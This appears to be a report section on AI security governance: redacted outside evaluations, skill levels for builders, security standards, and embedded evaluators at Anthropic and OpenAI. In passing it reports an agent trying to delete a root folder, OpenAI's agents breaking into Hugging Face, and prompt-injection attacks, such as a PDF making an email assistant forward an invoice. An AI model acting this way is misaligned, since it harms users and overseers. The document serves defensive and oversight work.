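Anthropic did use its right to redact in METR's later study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The terms still let the evaluators publish their main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether any finding depended heavily on the removed material. The evaluators also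 included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

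Neither METR report was a security test, and the case for secrecy is stronger in a penetration test while flaws remain unrepaired. But the client could still borrow METR's arrangement by publishing the dates of the test, the access it gave the testers, what it excluded and how many serious findings were still open, while keeping the flaws themselves private. A customer would learn much more from this than from a statement that an independent firm had tested the product.

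A client may also be reluctant to share secrets with testers because testers are targets too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a service that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

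If every client invents its own terms for sharing secrets, careful clients may share too little and careless ones too much. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study supported by Google, proposes common levels of access with matching security controls. Under such a scheme, a firm that only needs a test account for the email assistant would not also receive the assistant's source code.

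### Repairs and certificates

An outside firm's report improves security only if the client acts on it. Companies can ignore even their own internal warnings. Anthropic admits that its human reviewers dismissed automated warnings about some faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. An outside firm whose contract has ended may never learn that the client dismissed its warning.

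The contract can require a second test after the repairs, which should use adaptive attacks. Each serious finding also needs a due date and a named person responsible for the repair. Woodward criticised Irregular's own plans for improvement because they lacked dates, named owners and criteria that outsiders could use to verify them. A client could hold its own list of repairs to the same standard.

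A clean certificate can also go out of date, as Brundage and colleagues warned about audits of AI systems. SC Media makes the related point that a contract that says a test environment is isolated does not replace a record of how it was actually configured. If the email assistant becomes able to open attachments a month after its audit, the certificate does not cover attacks carried in attachments. The assistant's builders will know about the change before any auditor does, so the contract should require them to tell the auditor, and somebody on the team has to recognise that the new feature affects security.

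## How much security each role needs, in standards, law and practice

The builder who lets the email assistant open attachments needs to realise that it will now read files written by strangers, and to tell someone. She doesn't need to know how to hide an attack in a PDF, but the person who tries to hijack the assistant that way does, and that takes far more skill. It therefore helps to ask what each person has to be able to do, because asking whether builders should be "security experts" hides this difference.

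### Three levels of skill

Someone with security literacy can recognise a risk and knows whom to ask about it. The builder who reports the attachment feature has this literacy. The start-up employee who thought evasion required stealing the company's keys lacked it, because he would have seen no reason to ask.

Someone with working competence can write a threat model for the component they build and repair flaws that others report. For the attachment reader, they might write that anyone who knows the user's address can send a file, that the attacker wants other messages in the mailbox, and that the attacker never sees the assistant's answers. If a tester shows that a PDF made the assistant forward an invoice, a competent builder stops the attachment reader from triggering outgoing emails, while a less competent one blocks only the sentence the tester used.

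Someone with expertise can find attacks that nobody has reported, including ones that get past defences built to stop them. Few people have expertise in every area. CAISI's team needed skill in both conventional software and prompt injection to break into ChatGPT Agent. A model builder may be an expert on jailbreaks but barely literate in access control, so a job title is a poor guide to a person's level.

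The table applies these levels to the five tasks of securing a system. Each cell gives the lowest level that seems adequate.

| Task | Model builders | In-house specialists | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the threat model | Working competence: write it for their own component | Expertise: add attackers' methods and connect the components | Expertise: look for attackers the company left out |
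| Decide what the system may do | Working competence: give each feature the least access it needs | Expertise: review the design, with authority to delay it | Expertise: advise, if the company asks early enough |
| Find flaws | Literacy: report odd behaviour and run tests that others supply | Expertise: attack each new version | Expertise: attack without the builders' assumptions |
| Judge and repair flaws | Working competence: change the code, instructions or permissions | Expertise: judge how an attacker could combine flaws | Working competence: explain the attack and suggest a repair |
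| Check the repair | Working competence: repeat old attacks and confirm that ordinary mail still works | Expertise: design adaptive attacks | Expertise: design adaptive attacks |

Under this division, builders need working competence for four of the tasks and expertise for none. The main exception is a builder whose product is a defence, such as a prompt injection filter, because testing it properly takes some of an attacker's skill.

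The division is a judgement based on the cases and studies so far, and nobody has tested it against an alternative. It also depends on builders having someone to ask. If the email assistant's builders have no in-house specialist or outside adviser, they may worry about risks but not know how to deal with them.

### What official documents ask of builders

Official documents describe training in less detail. In the United States, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024, SP 800-218A) adds AI-specific advice to NIST's general framework for secure software. It marks each task as high, medium or low priority.

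The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for a European standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The standards body ETSI adopted the European standard in December 2025 and gave national bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. None of the four documents is a law. The oldest, the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, came out in 2023 with the backing of agencies from 18 countries.

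| Document | What it asks for | Awareness or skill |
|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, task PO.2.2 | Training suited to each role, and periodic reviews of staff proficiency | Skill, with no stated pass mark |
| UK government, provisions 1.2 and 1.2.2 | All staff stay aware of AI threats; developers receive training in secure coding and system design for AI | Awareness for all staff, training for developers |
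| ETSI, provisions 5.1.1-2 and 5.1.1-2.2 | The same, in almost the same words | Awareness for all staff, training for developers |
| NCSC, section 1 | Data scientists and developers "maintain an awareness" of threats; developers receive training in secure coding and AI practices | Awareness, plus training |

A company could meet the British and European provisions by sending every developer on a course, even if they learned nothing from it. PO.2.2 is the only one of the four training clauses under which the employer should check what people can do afterwards.

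Even assessors may ask only about the training a company gives, not what its staff can do. P-SSCRM's *G.4.1 Role-based training*, part of a framework for managing risks in the software supply chain, calls for "literacy and role-based training". To answer its assessment questions, a company describes its training and how it schedules and monitors that training. An attendance list might be enough. An assessor would learn more by giving a builder a small component with a known flaw and asking for a threat model and a repair.

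Other clauses require skill indirectly. The UK code requires anyone who follows it to analyse threats to their systems (developers "shall" do so). It doesn't specify who must do the analysis, so a company could hire someone. But the code also requires the company to address security risks through threat modelling whenever it adds or changes a setting. The email assistant's team may change settings every week, and calling in a firm each time would be slow and expensive, so in practice somebody on the team needs working competence.

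SP 800-218A makes risk modelling a high priority too, and lists threats that a builder trained only in conventional security might miss, such as poisoned training data and the theft of model weights. It also recommends a design review by a qualified person who was not involved in the design. This fits the evidence that designers are poor judges of their own defences. The reviewer does not have to come from outside the company, and can be a colleague from another team.

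The UK code and the ETSI standard recommend independent testers with skills relevant to AI, using the word "should", but use the stronger "shall" for training developers. Similarly, Booth and colleagues give training high priority but recommend periodic audits under a task of medium priority. Digital Watch's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) reproduces a later part of the NCSC's text, under which developers are expected to red-team a system before releasing it and to have incident responders trained in AI. None of the documents presents outside testing as a replacement for training the company's own people.

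Booth and colleagues write that readers of their recommendations don't need to be experts in secure software or AI development, but that carrying out the recommendations may take such expertise. A company can presumably get it from its own staff or from an outside firm.

### Four ways to organise the work

A company can train every builder in security, give each team a security champion, keep a central team of specialists, or contract the work out. A security champion is a security-minded engineer who remains a builder but spends part of their time on security and acts as the team's link with the specialists.

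Suppose a company has 100 builders in ten teams, and each team makes three changes a week that could affect security. If a proper review of one change takes half a day, reviewing all 30 takes 15 working days every week. A central team would need three people who did nothing else.

Suppose instead that each team has a champion who spends one day a week on security. The ten champions can review 20 of the 30 changes. The remaining ten changes, presumably the harder ones, take one specialist a full week. Reviews still take 15 person-days a week, but two-thirds of the work has moved from specialists, who are hard to hire, to builders who already know the component.

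The champions are also present when their teams make small decisions that a central security team may never hear about, such as whether a chat window should load images automatically. The bank employee in Mink and colleagues' study had never worked on a project with the security team.

However, a champion has the same deadlines and manager as the rest of the team, and may share its false beliefs about attackers. Champions can also end up with the title but no time to do the work. If the champions in the example lose their weekly day whenever a launch is close, 20 changes go unreviewed in the weeks when the teams are probably making the most mistakes.

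Training everyone for two days a year would take 200 working days, a little less than one full-time post. It could give most builders security literacy. The other three arrangements depend on that literacy, because a champion or specialist can't review a change that nobody mentions. Training everyone is a poor way to produce experts, because most builders would rarely practise what they learned.

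A central team can afford people whose only job is to attack systems, including ones its own members did not design. It can also watch for problems that the builders don't see, as IBM's cybersecurity team did with the agent that tried to delete a root folder.

Contractors are the quickest way to get expertise, and for a company with no specialists they may be the only way. But a firm that visits once a year would arrive after about 1,500 of the changes in the example. It could find flaws that some of those changes had introduced, but it could not have prevented those flaws.

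There is little evidence of how well each arrangement works. The survey of app developers and Microsoft's experience after 2002 suggest that specialists help, but neither provides a comparison between champions and a central team. A company choosing between champions and a larger central team has to decide mainly on cost and on which decisions it fears nobody will review.

### What large AI companies do

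Microsoft has a central team that attacks its AI products. Bullwinkel and colleagues, in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), report that simple attacks written by hand often work, and that attackers rarely need the mathematical methods academic papers favour. They advise testers to look at the whole system as well as the model. In one case, an AI application for processing video used an outdated software component with a known type of flaw, which could have let an attacker send requests from inside the company's network.

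That case supports the division in the table. It took a specialist to think of attacking an AI product through its video software, but preventing the flaw required keeping a component up to date, which is well within a builder's working competence.

In 2026, Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security work. The move gave them time and a clear responsibility, which some of the IBM developers lacked, but it did not immediately make them specialists. Reassignment may therefore help even before any training does. It did not cover work that nobody had been assigned, such as checking the outside evaluations.

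### A five-person company and a frontier laboratory

The UK code counts a business as a developer if it creates or adapts an AI system, even if another company supplies the model. A five-person business that builds the email assistant on a rented model therefore faces the same clauses on training and threat analysis as OpenAI. A firm that only uses other companies' AI products in its own offices would probably count as a "system operator" and have fewer clauses to follow.

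Under the NCSC's guidelines, the supplier of an AI component should take on some of this burden by taking responsibility for security further down the chain, because businesses that use the component often lack the visibility or expertise to judge its risks. The supplier should choose secure default settings, warn customers about any risks it could not remove, and advise them on safe use.

This helps secure the model but not the assistant's access to the mailbox. The supplier can train the model to resist prompt injection and warn that some attacks will succeed, but it can't decide whether the assistant should send mail without approval, because it may not know that the assistant exists. Booth and colleagues suggest a written agreement that names the party responsible for each task. The five-person company's agreement should also set how much notice the company gets before the supplier changes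 the model, since a new version may respond differently to the same malicious email. ETSI recommends that developers help their customers prepare for such changes, for example by letting them try the new version first.

At least one of the five needs working competence, and the rest need literacy. None of them has to be an expert, but the company will have to buy some expertise. It can hardly follow SP 800-218A's advice on design review on its own, because all five probably helped with the design. Having an outside specialist review the plans for a day before anyone writes the code might help more than a longer penetration test after launch, when separating the model that reads mail from the one that sends it would mean rebuilding the product.

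A frontier laboratory, which trains the most capable models, has enough staff to review designs and attack its own products in-house. It also has more to protect than the five-person company, which never holds a frontier model's weights. A laboratory researcher who copies the weights to a convenient but poorly protected server could give an attacker the whole model. SP 800-218A advises developers to monitor training continuously, store reward models (which score a model's outputs during training) separately, and consider preventing all human access to model weights.

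More of the laboratory's builders therefore need working competence in security, including researchers who never work on products. The laboratory also needs full-time experts, because it changes its models often and some of the systems it must attack are unreleased. It might still hire outsiders for skills it lacks, or to find what its own attackers have missed. It also invites them because governments, customers and the public want someone else's judgement.

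### Audits required by states

Two state measures deal with that demand. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of auditors.

An annual audit depends on considerable security knowledge inside the company. Staff have to keep the records the auditor will ask for, explain them, and act on the findings. They also have to judge every change made over the next twelve months, because the last audit won't cover it. A company that paid for an audit instead of keeping specialists would have no one to do this work.

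A registry shows which auditors are on it, but not whether a particular auditor saw the email assistant's code or only tested it from outside, so the customer needs to know enough about security to ask.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

In September 2026, large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). CNBC reports that it is still unclear who will pay the evaluators, what they will be able to see and how they will report.

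Earlier that month, Anthropic and then OpenAI had promised to go further and admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Apollo Research, which hopes to do such work, makes the case for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about the company's monitoring or how its staff respond to a warning.

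Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI specialist owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Faculty may have excellent expertise, but it has more to lose from an unwelcome report than a firm with no other ties to Anthropic.

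By mid-October, Anthropic had also given METR's team access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio as a further evaluator and says the aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. Anthropic thus accepts part of the argument that builders have knowledge outsiders lack, but it also assumes that a company can pass that knowledge on, given enough access and conversation.

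Embedded evaluators need time to run their own checks as well as to learn what the company's staff know, because the staff can be wrong. Before July 2026, an evaluator who understood Anthropic's cyber tests as well as Anthropic did would have wrongly believed that the tests had no internet connection.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The details come from Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the announcements at length:

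- Apollo Research will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It will set its own priorities within the access agreed.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
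- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

OpenAI says the assessors will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, unreleased versions of models and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI's wording supports him, since an employee's access doesn't usually depend on an agreed list of four claims. But this is a first phase, and OpenAI could widen the access later.

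Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work than an audit, as Mowshowitz also points out. The work may well make the models safer, but a customer who wants a judgement they can rely on should give more weight to the reports by Apollo and METR.

### Who may publish, and who may talk

The companies and evaluators argued about publication before they reached these agreements. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, from unnamed sources, that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic disputes that this describes all its talks. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.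 OpenAI said it seeks only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

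That condition matters because much of what builders know is not written down. An engineer might tell Apollo that the team ignores a certain alarm because it goes off too often. Apollo could use the remark to decide where to look, but would need logs or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it.

Engineers also have to feel free to make such remarks. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors, according to CNBC. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Either way, an embedded evaluator would learn less if employees were unsure what they were allowed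 to say, so the company should tell them in writing.

Most of this work concerns models that might act against their own developers. It would not establish whether a stranger can hijack the email assistant, and a five-person company is unlikely to have an evaluator on staff. The assistant's customers will depend on the one builder who can write a threat model, the specialist who reviewed the plans, and whatever tests the company can afford.
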